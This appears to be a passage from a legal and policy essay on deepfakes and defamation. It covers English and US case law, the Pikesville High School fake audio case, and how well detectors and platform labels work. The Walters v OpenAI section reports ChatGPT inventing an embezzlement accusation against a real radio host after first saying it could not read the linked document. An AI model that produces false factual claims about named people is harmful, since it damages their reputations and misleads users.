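Publishers can still be liable under this ruling. Because of the actors' concession, the judges did not have to decide whether this text neutralised these pictures. Lord Bridge said that the answer could be finely balanced and would depend on how the publisher set out the material. Lord Nicholls warned that newspapers with defamatory headlines were "playing with fire", since an ordinary reader might miss a correction far down the article, especially one on a later page. According to 5RB's *Charleston & Smith v News Group Newspapers Ltd*, a case note from a London barristers' chambers, a claim is unlikely to succeed if the article, headline or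 caption makes clear that the image is altered. According to the same note, a judge should take the question away from a jury only when the accompanying text obviously neutralises the image.

This would probably protect someone who kept the word "fake" on screen throughout a video. A disclaimer at the end of a description that most phones cut off is more like the explanation on a later page that Lord Nicholls discussed. A label that meets the European rules should usually be enough.

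The antidote must also be part of the same publication. In a 1999 Scottish case, a judge read three newspaper articles together because they were in one edition and referred to each other. A fact-check that another newspaper prints a week later has no such connection with the fake, so it could reduce the harm but would not change what the fake originally meant. Since the Duke of Brunswick's case, English courts have treated each separate publication as a new ground for suing. A stranger who crops the label off a fake and reposts it would therefore be publishing it without an antidote, and could be liable even if the person who made the fake was not.

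The actors may have objected to the pictures themselves as much as to any suggestion that they had posed for them. Libel law could not address that objection, because a reader who understood that the pictures were fake learned nothing false about the actors. Kirkpatrick's argument that people should control the use of their own faces would support a claim other than libel in a case like theirs.

### Serious harm in fact

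Section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013 changed English law so that a statement is defamatory only if its publication has seriously harmed the claimant's reputation or is likely to. The UK Supreme Court settled what a claimant must show under this test in *Lachaux v Independent Print Ltd and another* (2019). Bruno Lachaux, a French engineer, had sued three newspapers over articles about his treatment of his former wife during their marriage and divorce. The newspapers argued that the articles had not done him serious harm.

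The Court of Appeal had found for Lachaux based mainly on the words' inherent tendency to damage his reputation. The Supreme Court also found for him, but held that this tendency was no longer enough. Judges must also consider how the publication actually affected, or probably would affect, the opinions of the people who received it. Otherwise, the court said, the Act would have changed almost nothing.

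A claimant does not have to call readers to testify that they thought less of the claimant. The trial judge in *Lachaux* relied on what the articles meant, how the newspapers had published them, Lachaux's situation and what was inherently probable, and the Supreme Court approved. A judge could use the same method on a fake video that has reached hundreds of the agent's neighbours, and would probably infer that some of them believed it.

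The 2013 Act makes it much harder to rely on recipients who knew the accusation was false. *Hough* may still apply to what words mean, but a viewer whose opinion of the agent did not change adds little to a case for serious harm. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects a claimant to struggle in England if the only recipient did not believe the accusation.

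The case is harder if 5 of the firm's 100 clients believe the video and the employer dismisses the agent because it expects 20 to leave. The agent could argue that losing a job is as real an impact as a publication can have, and that the employer was among the people who received it. The publisher could answer that the Act concerns harm to reputation, that the other 95 clients' opinions of the agent have not changed, and that the employer's wrong forecast caused the rest of the harm. The reasoning in *Lachaux* supports the agent because actual consequences matter under it, but it also supports the publisher because those consequences are to be found in people's opinions. The Supreme Court did not have to choose between these arguments, because nobody suggested that readers of the articles had merely worried about what other readers believed.

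The agent would do best to avoid the argument by concentrating on the five people who believed the video. If the accusation is grave enough, and those five include people whose business or references matter to the agent, a judge might find serious harm to the agent's reputation among them and treat the dismissal as evidence of it. The letting firm could also sue if the video made the firm itself look bad. It would have to show that the harm to its reputation caused or is likely to cause serious financial loss, and losing 16 clients worth $10,000 each would be a strong start.

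### A chatbot's false accusation

In Walters v. OpenAI, a Georgia court considered a chatbot's falsehood that the person who received it did not believe. Bloomberg Law described the case as apparently the first lawsuit to allege that a chatbot had produced defamatory content. The falsehood was text rather than a fake recording, but the judge faced the same question of whether anyone must believe a falsehood for it to be defamatory.

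In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. ChatGPT accurately summarised the parts of the complaint that Riehl pasted in. When he then gave it a link instead, it first replied that it could not open links, but after several more attempts it invented an account in which Mark Walters, described as the foundation's treasurer, was accused of embezzlement. Walters was a radio host with no connection to the case. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, already had a press release about the lawsuit, and established within about 90 minutes that the account was false.

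Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, before any trial, on three grounds. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), one ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as a statement of actual facts. Riehl had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and the chatbot had just told him that it could not read the document.

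Lawyers disagree about how much Riehl's own disbelief mattered to the ruling. Loeb & Loeb cite it as support for the finding about a reasonable reader. *Defamation in the AI Age*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, treats it as a separate finding. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, says the judge held that the output had no defamatory meaning because Riehl did not believe it. If Goldman is right, the ruling directly contradicts *Hough*. On the narrower reading, the judge still applied the reasonable-reader test but assumed that the reader knew everything Riehl knew.

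The narrower reading would still matter to the letting agent. If the forger had sent the video only to the employer, with a note admitting that it was fake, a reasonable person in the employer's position would not have taken it as fact. If the forger had sent it without a note, the employer would have had no special knowledge until the technician revealed the truth. If the forger had sent it to the clients, the court would have to ask whether a reasonable client would have taken it as fact, and a report kept by the employer would be irrelevant.

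The other two grounds concerned fault and damages. Walters had not shown what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. The judge refused to rule that releasing a chatbot that sometimes makes mistakes is negligent in itself, because that would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it was. As a public figure on gun rights, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it was probably false. On damages, he had admitted under questioning that the output had not harmed him.

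The agent would do better on all these points. A letting agent is not usually a public figure, and a forger knows that the video is false, so the agent should be able to prove even actual malice. To win against people who shared the video in good faith, the agent would have to show that they were at least careless. Anderson adds two obstacles that have little to do with belief. A federal statute appears to protect websites from liability for what their users post, and those users are often anonymous.

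*Walters* leaves the effect of general disclaimers most uncertain. Goldman observes that if notices about errors are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind cannot succeed. Tedone doubts that courts will keep giving such notices as much weight once people come to trust chatbots at work and stop checking them. Riehl's case is a poor guide to how courts will treat a notice alone, because he also knew the foundation, had the press release and had watched ChatGPT contradict itself. A forger's notice that "some videos on this account may be AI" would tell viewers far less, and the reasoning in *Charleston* suggests that it would not be an antidote to a realistic video of a named person.

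### What a judgment would do for the agent

*Pure Reputational Harm* (2014), an American law article, quotes the Restatement's list of the purposes of defamation law, which are to compensate and vindicate the claimant and to deter people from publishing defamatory statements. When a claimant's audience knows the truth but fears what others think, the claimant may have losses to compensate even though that audience doesn't need a court to tell it the statement was false.

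Compensation covers loss that has already happened. If the agent earned $40,000 a year and was out of work for six months, the provable loss is $20,000. The employer could testify that they dismissed the agent because of the video, which would prove both the loss and that the employer did not believe the accusation. The forger would answer that the dismissal was the employer's free choice. But the Restatement's definition includes deterring people from dealing with the claimant, so an American court would have less reason than an English one to treat this kind of loss as outside the law's scope.

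A $20,000 payment would give the clients no information about one another. If each still expects the others to avoid the agent, the next employer will have the same reason as the last not to employ the agent.

Presumed damages matter most to claimants like the agent. Anderson defends them partly because they spare claimants from persuading friends to exaggerate how far their opinion has fallen. The agent's friends, if honest, would say that it had not fallen at all, and without the presumption that testimony would weaken the agent's case. Since 1974 American claimants have generally had to prove actual malice to use the presumption, at least on matters of public concern, and a forger's knowledge that the material is false should satisfy that requirement. Walters could not use the presumption because he had admitted that he was not harmed.

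Anderson once argued that every claimant should have to prove an injury to reputation, but he later came to think that defamation law also vindicates a person's honour and upholds standards of civility, which a court can do even when nobody can show a loss. Dow Jones's lawyers argued in *Jameel* that if the aim is vindication, a court could simply declare the statement false without awarding damages. Jameel's barrister replied that judges would often find such a declaration impossible to frame, and that the presumption of damage need not cost a publisher more than a penny. The Court of Appeal kept the presumption.

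A declaration would help the letting agent more than the penny. A court with no interest in the firm would be stating publicly that the agent never said the words, and everyone would know that the others could read the statement too. This kind of public correction works well in the coordination models. Under the Defamation Act 2013, English judges can similarly order a losing defendant to publish a summary of the judgment. Its effect would depend on where it appeared. A notice on the forger's own account might reach nobody who matters, while one sent to the firm's whole client list could show each client what the others had been told.

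Retractions can reach the right audience sooner. If a local news site ran the video as genuine, a retraction there would reach many of the people whose opinions matter to the agent. American law gives both sides some reason to seek one. In Georgia a claimant who has not asked for a correction cannot recover punitive damages, which was another of Walters's difficulties. In California a publisher who retracts properly owes only "special" damages, which cover specific financial losses. The agent could still recover lost wages, but not damages for humiliation. An anonymous forger is unlikely to retract anything, and readers would have little reason to believe him if he did.

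Courts are also slow. Judge Cason ruled two years after Riehl's conversation with ChatGPT, and Jameel's case was still at the preliminary stage nearly two years after the article appeared. A judgment that may come in 2028 doesn't help an employer who has to decide by Monday. In the meantime, the employer may take the agent's failure to sue as an admission of guilt, as participants in Arbel's experiment were inclined to do.

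### Reasons not to widen liability

Some people would still have no claim, most obviously those whose employers panic over a fake that was clearly labeled from the start. Lawmakers could help them by making publishers liable for any loss that an audience's fears foreseeably cause, even if the fake was labeled. But publishers would then have less reason to label fakes, since a clear label now protects them from defamation claims but would not protect them from this new liability. Clear labels also keep most viewers from being deceived.

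Allowing defamation claims when nobody believed the fake would also expose people who report on fakes to liability. The *News of the World* may have printed the pictures of the two actors for more than their news value, but its article did tell readers that they were fake. A fact-checker who shows a few seconds of a video to debunk it also tells viewers that it is fake, yet an employer of the person shown might still worry about clients who will remember only the images.

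A speaker can usually work out what a reasonable viewer will understand from a video, but nobody can easily foresee what an employer will guess that clients will guess about one another. Much of the loss may come from a wrong guess. If 5 clients believe the video and the employer expects 20 to leave, as in the earlier example, the publisher would be paying for 15 departures that the employer only imagined. Stricter liability can also make the remaining accusations more believable, according to Arbel and Mungan's models.

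*Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) explains that US courts generally treat video and audio as expression, so a legislature that wants to ban deepfakes must stay within the narrow categories of speech that the First Amendment does not protect, or meet a very demanding test. It adds that existing civil and criminal laws already cover many harmful uses of deepfakes without singling out the technology.

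Judge Cason's objection to holding AI companies liable without fault would apply even more strongly to a rule that did not require anyone to believe the defamatory statement. Clay Calvert, writing for the think tank AEI, argues that the ruling rewards developers for working to reduce false output and discourages journalists from relying on it. Goldman cautions that if courts judge care by industry practice, the largest company in effect sets its own standard, which smaller rivals may not be able to afford to meet.

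None of these objections helps a forger who posts an unlabelled video to get someone sacked. The forger deliberately made a false statement of fact, and a court can find it defamatory by considering how a reasonable viewer would understand the video. The remaining difficulty in England is the requirement to show serious harm to reputation. Judges could resolve this without a new statute by accepting a dismissal as evidence of such harm, even when the employer was not deceived.

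The agent could also seek compensation from the employer, whose decision caused the loss. That claim would fall under employment law and would not burden speech. But in nearly every American state an employer may dismiss a worker without a good reason, so the forger may be the only person the agent can sue.

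## The Pikesville High School recording

A real case similar to the letting agent example is that of Eric Eiswert, a high school principal in Maryland. In January 2024 his employer removed him from his school over an audio clip in which he seemed to insult Black students and Jewish families. Police announced in April that the clip was not authentic, but he did not return as principal of the school. Reporters followed the case from the first upload to the lawsuits, so we can compare what people knew at each stage with what they did.

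### The first week

Eiswert was principal of Pikesville High School, in a Baltimore suburb with large Black and Jewish populations. Lake's *A school principal faced threats after being accused of offensive language* drew on a sworn police statement for the background. Eiswert had been investigating a payment of almost $2,000 to the roommate of the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, and had talked to Darien about not renewing his contract. On 16 January an unidentified Gmail user sent an audio file to Darien and two other teachers. One teacher, who did not get along with Eiswert, admitted passing it to a student who she knew would spread it quickly.

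The next day a popular Instagram account posted the clip. The speaker complained about "ungrateful Black kids" and said that one more complaint from a Jew would make him "join the other side". Within hours one copy had nearly two million views, about 60 times the population of Pikesville, according to the BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community*.

Eiswert told detectives the same day that he had never said these things and that he suspected Darien. Billy Burke, who led the administrators' union, told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that AI had generated the clip. He later explained that he had been suspicious because the supposed conversation had only one voice and no school noise. The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, wrote to the school community that the statements were deeply disturbing and that the district could not yet confirm the recording. The district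 put Eiswert on paid leave, and two other administrators took over the school.

Threats followed at once. One person told Eiswert that the world would be better if he were dead. By 23 January police were guarding his house, and Burke addressed a school board meeting by telephone because he had received harassing emails and did not feel safe attending.

The Banner asked people that week whether they believed the clip. A woman who had once run Eiswert's department said the voice was not his, and another former colleague said they had never heard him disparage anyone over race. Several of his former students believed the clip. One of them, the civil rights activist DeRay Mckesson, told his more than 938,000 followers on X that Eiswert should lose his job. A current student said she had worried about his views of minorities before the clip appeared.

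The simple model of reputation predicts this kind of split. With the rates in the letting example, an untested recording multiplies the odds of guilt by 11. A colleague who had thought there was a 1 per cent chance that Eiswert would say such things would raise that to 10 per cent, while a former student who had thought there was a 30 per cent chance would raise it to more than 80. If both then accepted that the clip was fake, they would return to 1 and 30 per cent. Detection can therefore undo a fake's effect on someone's opinion without changing the opinion they held before, whether or not it was fair.

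Other people's false denials also made Eiswert's true one less credible. Richard Forno, a cybersecurity specialist, told The Banner on the first day that he had seen chief executives and officials blame AI for comments attributed to them. When The Banner reported the union's explanation, many readers took it for an excuse. The liar's dividend harms honest people because each guilty person who falsely claims a recording is fake makes an innocent person's denial harder to believe.

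### From the first analysis to the conviction

If the allegations in Eiswert's later complaint are right, detection was quick. He alleges that within 48 hours the union gave the district an expert analysis, which found the clip at least substantially altered and possibly fabricated entirely with AI. But Burke told Banerji (*Deepfakes Expose Public School Employees to New Threats*, 2024) that the union had given its experts' evidence to the police, along with the results of a polygraph test that Eiswert had passed. Both accounts may be true, but much of the case against the district depends on what the district itself had in January.

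In March The Banner published the opinions of two outside specialists. Siwei Lyu, who directs a media forensics laboratory at the University at Buffalo, ran the clip through five detection programs. Four classed it as AI-generated with 99 per cent certainty and the fifth with 74 per cent. The head of the detection company Reality Defender also thought it was almost certainly AI-generated. Lyu warned that such tools were not as good as DNA or fingerprint evidence and that a court would want other evidence.

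Police also traced the email, using Google's records, to an internet address belonging to a relative of Darien and to Darien's own phone number. On 25 April, 99 days after the clip reached Instagram, they arrested him and announced that they had "conclusive evidence that the recording was not authentic".

Experts were more certain that the clip was not a genuine recording than about how it was made. *Disgruntled high school athletic director uses AI to clone principal's voice* (Finley, 2024) reports that Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, found that someone had spliced several recordings together, but that he had not confirmed the clip was fully AI-generated. *A Deep Dive Into the Pikesville, MD, Racist/Antisemitic Deepfake Audio* (Berman) reports that Catalin Grigoras, the main expert witness at a January 2025 hearing, could not confirm this either. He found six major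 breaks in the sound and 44 seconds of speech without a breath, and concluded that the clip was not an original recording.

A hostile listener could therefore still argue that the clip was spliced from words Eiswert had really said in some other context. Evidence from Darien's phone largely ruled this out, but investigators needed nine months to get into the device. According to the prosecutors' account in *'Life will never be the same'* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025), Darien had searched for "AI Voice Cloning", bought a subscription to a website and uploaded a recording of a private conversation with Eiswert to generate the clip.

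On 28 April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to disturbing school operations, which means he accepted that prosecutors could prove the charge but did not admit guilt. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail, out of a maximum of six.

### What the district knew and what it did

| Date | Evidence that the clip was fake | What the district did |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2024 | Denials by Eiswert and his union | Condemned the remarks, said it could not confirm the recording and began an investigation |
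| About 19 January | The union's expert analysis, according to Eiswert's complaint | Did not mention it publicly |
| 30 January | No official finding, with police helping to analyse the clip | Declined to comment on reports of AI |
| March | Published opinions of two outside specialists | Declined to comment and kept Eiswert on leave |
| 25 April | The police announcement | Accepted the finding and left the two stand-ins in charge |
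| Later in 2024 | The same | Moved Eiswert to Sparrows Point Middle School |

Until April, the district's uncertainty could explain most of this. Putting a principal on leave protects students if the recording is real, and keeps him away from an angry public if it is not. Rogers told reporters on 30 January that she would share definitive information as soon as she had it (Price, 2024, *Pikesville High principal still facing scrutiny by school system*). When a reporter asked in April why the district had taken three months to vindicate Eiswert, Rogers answered that the district had said it could not vouch for the recording and had asked people not to rush to judgment. If the union did deliver its analysis in January, the district had better grounds for doubt than the public knew, but it could still reasonably have wanted an opinion from someone who did not represent Eiswert.

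Doubt about the clip cannot explain what happened after 25 April. Eiswert did not return to Pikesville that school year, and according to his complaint he had no say in the transfer. At this stage he most resembled the letting agent whose employer knows the truth and worries about the clients. But the district may have feared for his safety, or wanted to avoid a second change of leadership weeks before the summer. It may also have had reservations about him unrelated to the clip. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what Rogers thought parents believed, and the public record does not show that.

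### Harm before and after the announcement

Most of the threats, the many angry calls to the school and the three months of leave came before the police announcement. The people who were angry mostly seem to have believed the clip, so the harm came largely from ordinary deception, even if the district was undecided about whether the clip was real.

The announcement changed some minds. After police brought charges, the activist Mckesson admitted that the clip had fooled him, according to NDTV. Police had concluded that the recording was fake and had also given a culprit, a motive and a method, much as a full fact-check would. Mckesson's change of mind doesn't show which of these persuaded him.

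Some people did not know that the clip was fake, and others knew but were still upset. In August 2024 a woman who lived opposite the school talked to the BBC's reporter for several minutes as though the clip were real, until her husband reminded her that it was fake. She had already known, and said she was still angry. Alfie Malone, a Baltimore podcaster who had shared the clip and regretted it, thought that many people in the city still did not know it was fake. The reporter often hears people who learn that they have believed a fake say some version of "even if it's not real, it's what I think they think".

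Better publicity would help the people Malone had in mind, but not the woman opposite the school. At Darien's sentencing, the judge said that a "good section of the community" would always see Eiswert differently, "whether it's deserved or not". The judge was guessing about other people's opinions, and an employer deciding where to place Eiswert would have to do the same.

### The two lawsuits

Eiswert sued on 7 January 2025. The Banner reports that the defendants included Darien, the district, Rogers and two teachers who had allegedly passed the clip to students without checking it. Eiswert alleged that Rogers had implied the clip was genuine by condemning its language, and that the district had known the truth but refused to correct the record. According to WMAR's *Former Pikesville principal sues Baltimore County school system*, he also alleged that the district had locked him out of his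 email and cut him off from colleagues. In late October 2025 a federal judge noted that the parties had settled. The Banner found that the terms were not in the court records and that the district had not disclosed them. The parties settled before any court had ruled on whether the district received the analysis. Eiswert was by then principal of Sparrows Point.

Kathryn Albert, the assistant principal at Pikesville in 2024, filed her own suit on 1 June 2026. The speaker in the clip says "Kathy, I'm done", and Albert says the public quickly decided that she was Kathy. She alleges that people called for her resignation, accused her of racism and threatened her online, and that the district failed to correct the record despite proof that the clip was fake. According to the Banner, her complaint also says that she installed security cameras, began seeing a therapist, and in June 2024 moved to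 a job supervising online learning to escape attention. She moved after the police announcement, so if her account is right, exposing the fake had not made her old job comfortable again.

Albert also alleges that the top search results for her name refer to the clip. Accurate articles about the fake can contribute to this, because they repeat the accusation beside her name when they correct it. Besides damages, she wants a public apology, which could reach the parents and colleagues whose opinions matter to her. Her case was still pending in summer 2026, according to Berman. A win against Darien alone might bring her little money. A federal court sentenced him in November 2026 for sexual exploitation of a child, a separate case with a 15-year minimum term (Segelbaum, 2026, *Ex-Pikesville athletic director at center of AI case sentenced*).

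### What speed or a public correction might have changed

The clip reached social media about half an hour after the email, and the threats came within the week. Even a perfect test within 48 hours would have come too late to stop the first wave. It could have shortened the 99 days, but only if an authority had accepted and announced the result.

The police spent much of that time finding out who had made the clip. The district did not need to know who made it to tell parents whether it was genuine. It could have commissioned an independent test in January and published the result while detectives kept looking for the sender. Secrecy would not have been a strong reason to wait, since the union had said publicly on the first day that the clip was AI-generated, so whoever made it already knew that people suspected a fake.

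Rogers's first message went to the whole school community, as a public correction would, but it corrected nothing. Parents could tell from it that the district found the words appalling and did not know whether Eiswert had said them. The district could not honestly have called the clip fake while it was unsure, but it could have said that Eiswert denied saying the words, that his leave was not a finding against him, and, if true, that his union had submitted an analysis.

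In April the district told the public that Darien had faked the clip with AI. Returning Eiswert to Pikesville, even for the last weeks of term, would have shown parents that the district expected other parents to accept him, which a statement could not do. It would also have been risky, because everyone would have seen if families had kept their children at home or the threats had resumed.

### Other schools

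We can't know what an earlier correction would have changed, and Eiswert had unusual help. His union hired experts, the FBI assisted the police and the national press took an interest. A letting agent would probably have had none of this. But most workplace fakes do not reach two million people, and a smaller audience is easier to correct. The clip was also tailored to its audience, with staff names and school jargon, and Malone told the BBC that it felt true because of the racism he had experienced.

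Similar accusations can also come from students, and some don't involve AI. Banerji mentions that in 2023, students in Carmel, New York, made a deepfake video of a middle school principal shouting racist slurs and threatening Black students. At Bethesda-Chevy Chase High School, also in Maryland, students accused a teacher named Engler of racism. The crew team he coached dismissed him, and the school put him on leave. According to FOX 5 DC's *Former Bethesda-Chevy Chase teacher wins $500K settlement after racism allegations*, Engler says the former principal admitted at trial to inventing a racist quotation that an email to parents had attributed to Engler.

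The jury awarded Engler $518,000, but the verdict did not give him back his team. It found the school board liable for defamation but not the principal, Fox News reports. Engler had alleged in his suit that the school sent the email before finishing its investigation and then refused to retract it. A synthetic media detector would have had nothing to examine. The case suggests that part of the problem at Pikesville was an old one, in which an employer speaks to parents before it knows the facts.

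The best comparison would be a school that exposed a fake within hours and kept its principal, but such a case gives reporters little to write about, so published cases are probably skewed towards failures. The fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon is still the clearest example of quick debunking, but it showed a public event at a famous building. The Pikesville clip was presented as a recording of a private conversation, and apart from Eiswert the obvious person to contradict it was Albert, the "Kathy" in the clip. According to Eiswert's complaint, Albert told detectives that she had not been present for any of the remarks. By her account, parents and students were calling her a racist too, so they might not have believed her if she had told them the same thing.

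## Detectors, labels and removal rules in use

Every detection program that a specialist ran on the Pikesville clip classified it as AI-generated. Employers and platforms that test videos from social media usually get much less reliable results.

### Detectors outside the laboratory

Researchers often test detectors on FaceForensics++, a collection of videos from 2019. In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that detectors that classify 99 per cent of that collection correctly are right only 68.2 per cent of the time on real-world deepfakes. They gathered clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms, where users add subtitles, stickers and beauty filters that can hide the traces detectors rely on. Forgers also use newer generators than those used to make the older collections.

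The percentage of answers a detector gets right can mislead, because it depends on the mix of real and fake material. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on 100 difficult images, 79 of them fake. A program that always answered "fake" would have scored 79 per cent. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Two video detectors had AUCs of 94.3 and 92.3 per cent on an older collection, but 49.8 and 63.1 per cent on the newer videos in *DF26* (2026).

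Anyone who uses a detector has to decide how many genuine videos it may flag as fake. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors set to flag 5 per cent of genuine videos. Depending on the generator, the detectors caught on average between 2.8 and 7.5 per cent of the fakes, compared with the 5 per cent that flagging videos at random at the same rate would have caught.

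Detectors do better when companies keep retraining them. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested the detector made by their own company, BitMind, on deepfakes that circulated in 2024. It caught 24 per cent of the fake videos while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the genuine ones. Later versions beat earlier ones on videos from generators that the earliest version was not trained on.

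An error rate of 1 per cent on genuine videos is still high for a platform. Suppose that users upload a million videos, of which 1,000 are deepfakes. A detector that has this error rate and catches 24 per cent of deepfakes would find 240 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 genuine videos, so about 98 per cent of its flags would be wrong.

An employer who tests one suspicious video is in a better position, because fakes are common among such videos. In the letting example, a flag from this detector would lower the audience's belief that the agent is guilty from 37 to 7 per cent. No flag would raise it only to 42 per cent, because the detector misses most fakes. A flag could clear an innocent agent, but three out of four innocent agents shown in fakes would not get one.

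Commercial tools are much better with images than with video. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested them in September 2025 on political images and videos that had circulated on social media. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Tool and material | Fakes passed as genuine | Genuine items flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender, images | 11 of 199 | 4 of 32 |
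| Hive, images | 37 of 200 | 1 of 32 |
| AI or Not, images | 24 of 200 | 1 of 32 |
| Hive, videos | 93 of 141 | 3 of 32 |
| AI or Not, videos | 24 of 141 | 19 of 32 |

Reality Defender classified 93.5 per cent of the images correctly, the best result of any tool. On video, every commercial tool got fewer right than a program that always answered "fake". Hive missed most of the fakes, while AI or Not flagged more than half of the genuine videos as fake, so an agent who really had insulted tenants on camera could well have used its result to support a false denial. The test included only 32 genuine videos, though, and the companies have presumably updated their tools since.

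### How often platforms apply labels

A platform can label a fake without a detector if the generator has marked the file. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested how well this works in October 2025. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, platforms that had all promised to label such material. They correctly labelled 169 posts, or 33 per cent.

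In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, every platform except Instagram had improved.

| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

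Part of the problem is that generators mark their output in different ways. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to *AI disclosure on social media* by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. But Instagram recognised some images from Meta's generator that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped to develop the C2PA standard, told Indicator that many platforms read provenance records but sometimes use them only internally. The audits counted visible labels, so they do not show how many files still carried their records after upload.

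These figures probably overstate the protection against a forger, who can remove marks or use a generator that adds none. In the letting example, viewers who thought that labels caught 67 per cent of all fakes would raise their belief in an unlabelled video from 37 to 62 per cent, enough for an employer with a 50 per cent threshold to dismiss the agent. Lin and colleagues also warn of this false reassurance.

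A label can also disappear when someone reposts the file. In March 2024 a member of the public in Sudan made a fake recording in which Hemedti, the leader of the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, plotted with civilian politicians. People knew at first that it was AI-generated, but others later shared it as genuine, and national television helped spread it, according to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025).

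### Genuine recordings taken for fakes

Detectors can harm the people who made or appear in genuine recordings. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) describes a test of five detectors in spring 2026 for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Each tool judged 15 authentic photographs from the war between the United States and Iran, and 10 of the 75 verdicts (13.3 per cent) wrongly called a photograph AI-generated. ScamAI made six of these errors, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one. Hive and Sightengine made none, but they were the worst at catching photographs that the testers had altered with AI to change their meaning. Sightengine caught only 5 of the 15 altered photographs.

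One wrong result can reach a huge audience if it suits someone's argument. After rumours that an Iranian strike had killed the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, he posted a video of himself in a café. Hive gave it a 96.9 per cent probability of being AI-generated, apparently because someone had slightly blurred the background, and people who thought he was dead cited the result as proof. Another genuine clip seemed to show him with six fingers. A post calling that one AI-generated got nearly five million views, Chopra (2026) reported in *What's real anymore?*

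Some people claim an image is AI-generated without using a real detector. A user on X posted coloured "heatmaps" to show that photographs of a strike on a Tehran square were AI-generated. In *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, anlen and Alimardani (2026), who work for the human rights organisation WITNESS, report that two forensic experts thought the heatmaps did not look like the output of real tools. A second photographer had captured the same scene seconds later from another position. The first photographer published his unedited pictures beside the edited ones, but that post had only 615 likes when he deleted it. In another case, a thread wrongly attacking a *New York Times* photograph had over 600,000 views, far more than the newspaper's correction.

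Chatbots can also mislead people trying to check a picture. For hours during the same war, the chatbot Grok kept wrongly describing a genuine picture of destruction as old, according to the European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines*.

People also distrust genuine recordings when they aren't using detection software. Listeners in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) identified 71.2 per cent of fake audio clips, close to the 72.9 per cent identified in 2021. But they were more likely than the earlier listeners to think genuine clips were fake.

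Evidence from Sudan shows that people's suspicion of a recording depends heavily on whom they support. Mohamed studied the most popular comments on two posts on X. The first, from March 2024, presented an AI-generated recording as the army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, ordering attacks on civilians. Of 106 comments, 82.1 per cent expressed distrust and 9.4 per cent trust. This does not show that the public is hard to fool, because only about a tenth of the reasons people gave for their distrust had to do with AI, and more than a third concerned the person who had posted the recording. Mohamed also counted commenters as distrusting if they accepted the recording and defended the general's orders, so the fake deceived more people than the 9.4 per cent counted as trusting it.

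In the second post, from July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a genuine leaked recording of him was AI-generated. Of 105 comments, 91.4 per cent rejected the claim and 1.9 per cent accepted it. The most common reason for rejecting it was that the conversation, with its overlapping voices and local jargon, was too complex for AI to have made, an argument that would be weaker today.

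Claims that a video was fake were more widely believed when many people wanted them to be true. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread a rumour that Hemedti was dead and that videos of him were fakes. The fact-checking organisation Beam Reports surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him since the rumour began, and only 52.6 per cent believed it was real. The rest distrusted it or were unsure. Detection tools had found no sign of a fake, but this evidently did not remove people's doubts.

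Mohamed cautions that comments are an imperfect measure of belief. People who comment on political posts may also be more partisan than those who only read them.

President Ali Bongo of Gabon fell ill abroad in October 2018, and officials said little about his condition, which gave people good reason to be suspicious of the government. When his New Year address appeared, some viewers took the video for a deepfake, although it was genuine. On 7 January 2019 soldiers seized the state radio station and announced a coup, which failed within hours. Hyska holds that the suspicion led to the attempt, but the soldiers' leader said on air that the address had increased doubts about Bongo's ability to govern. Someone who accepted that the video was genuine could still have had those doubts, because Bongo looked unwell in it. A trusted detector could have shown that the president was alive, but not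 that he was fit for office. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what deepfakes can do than it first appears.

### A newspaper's experiment with its readers

General warnings about fakes can make people doubt genuine recordings, as the bribery experiments found. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* tested how such a warning affects readers' behaviour. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, nearly all of them subscribers, took one of two randomly assigned online quizzes. One group saw three pairs of pictures and tried to say which were AI-generated. The other tried to say in which countries genuine pictures had been taken. The first group got 28 per cent of the answers right and the second 88 per cent, so the AI quiz showed readers how easily they could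 be fooled.

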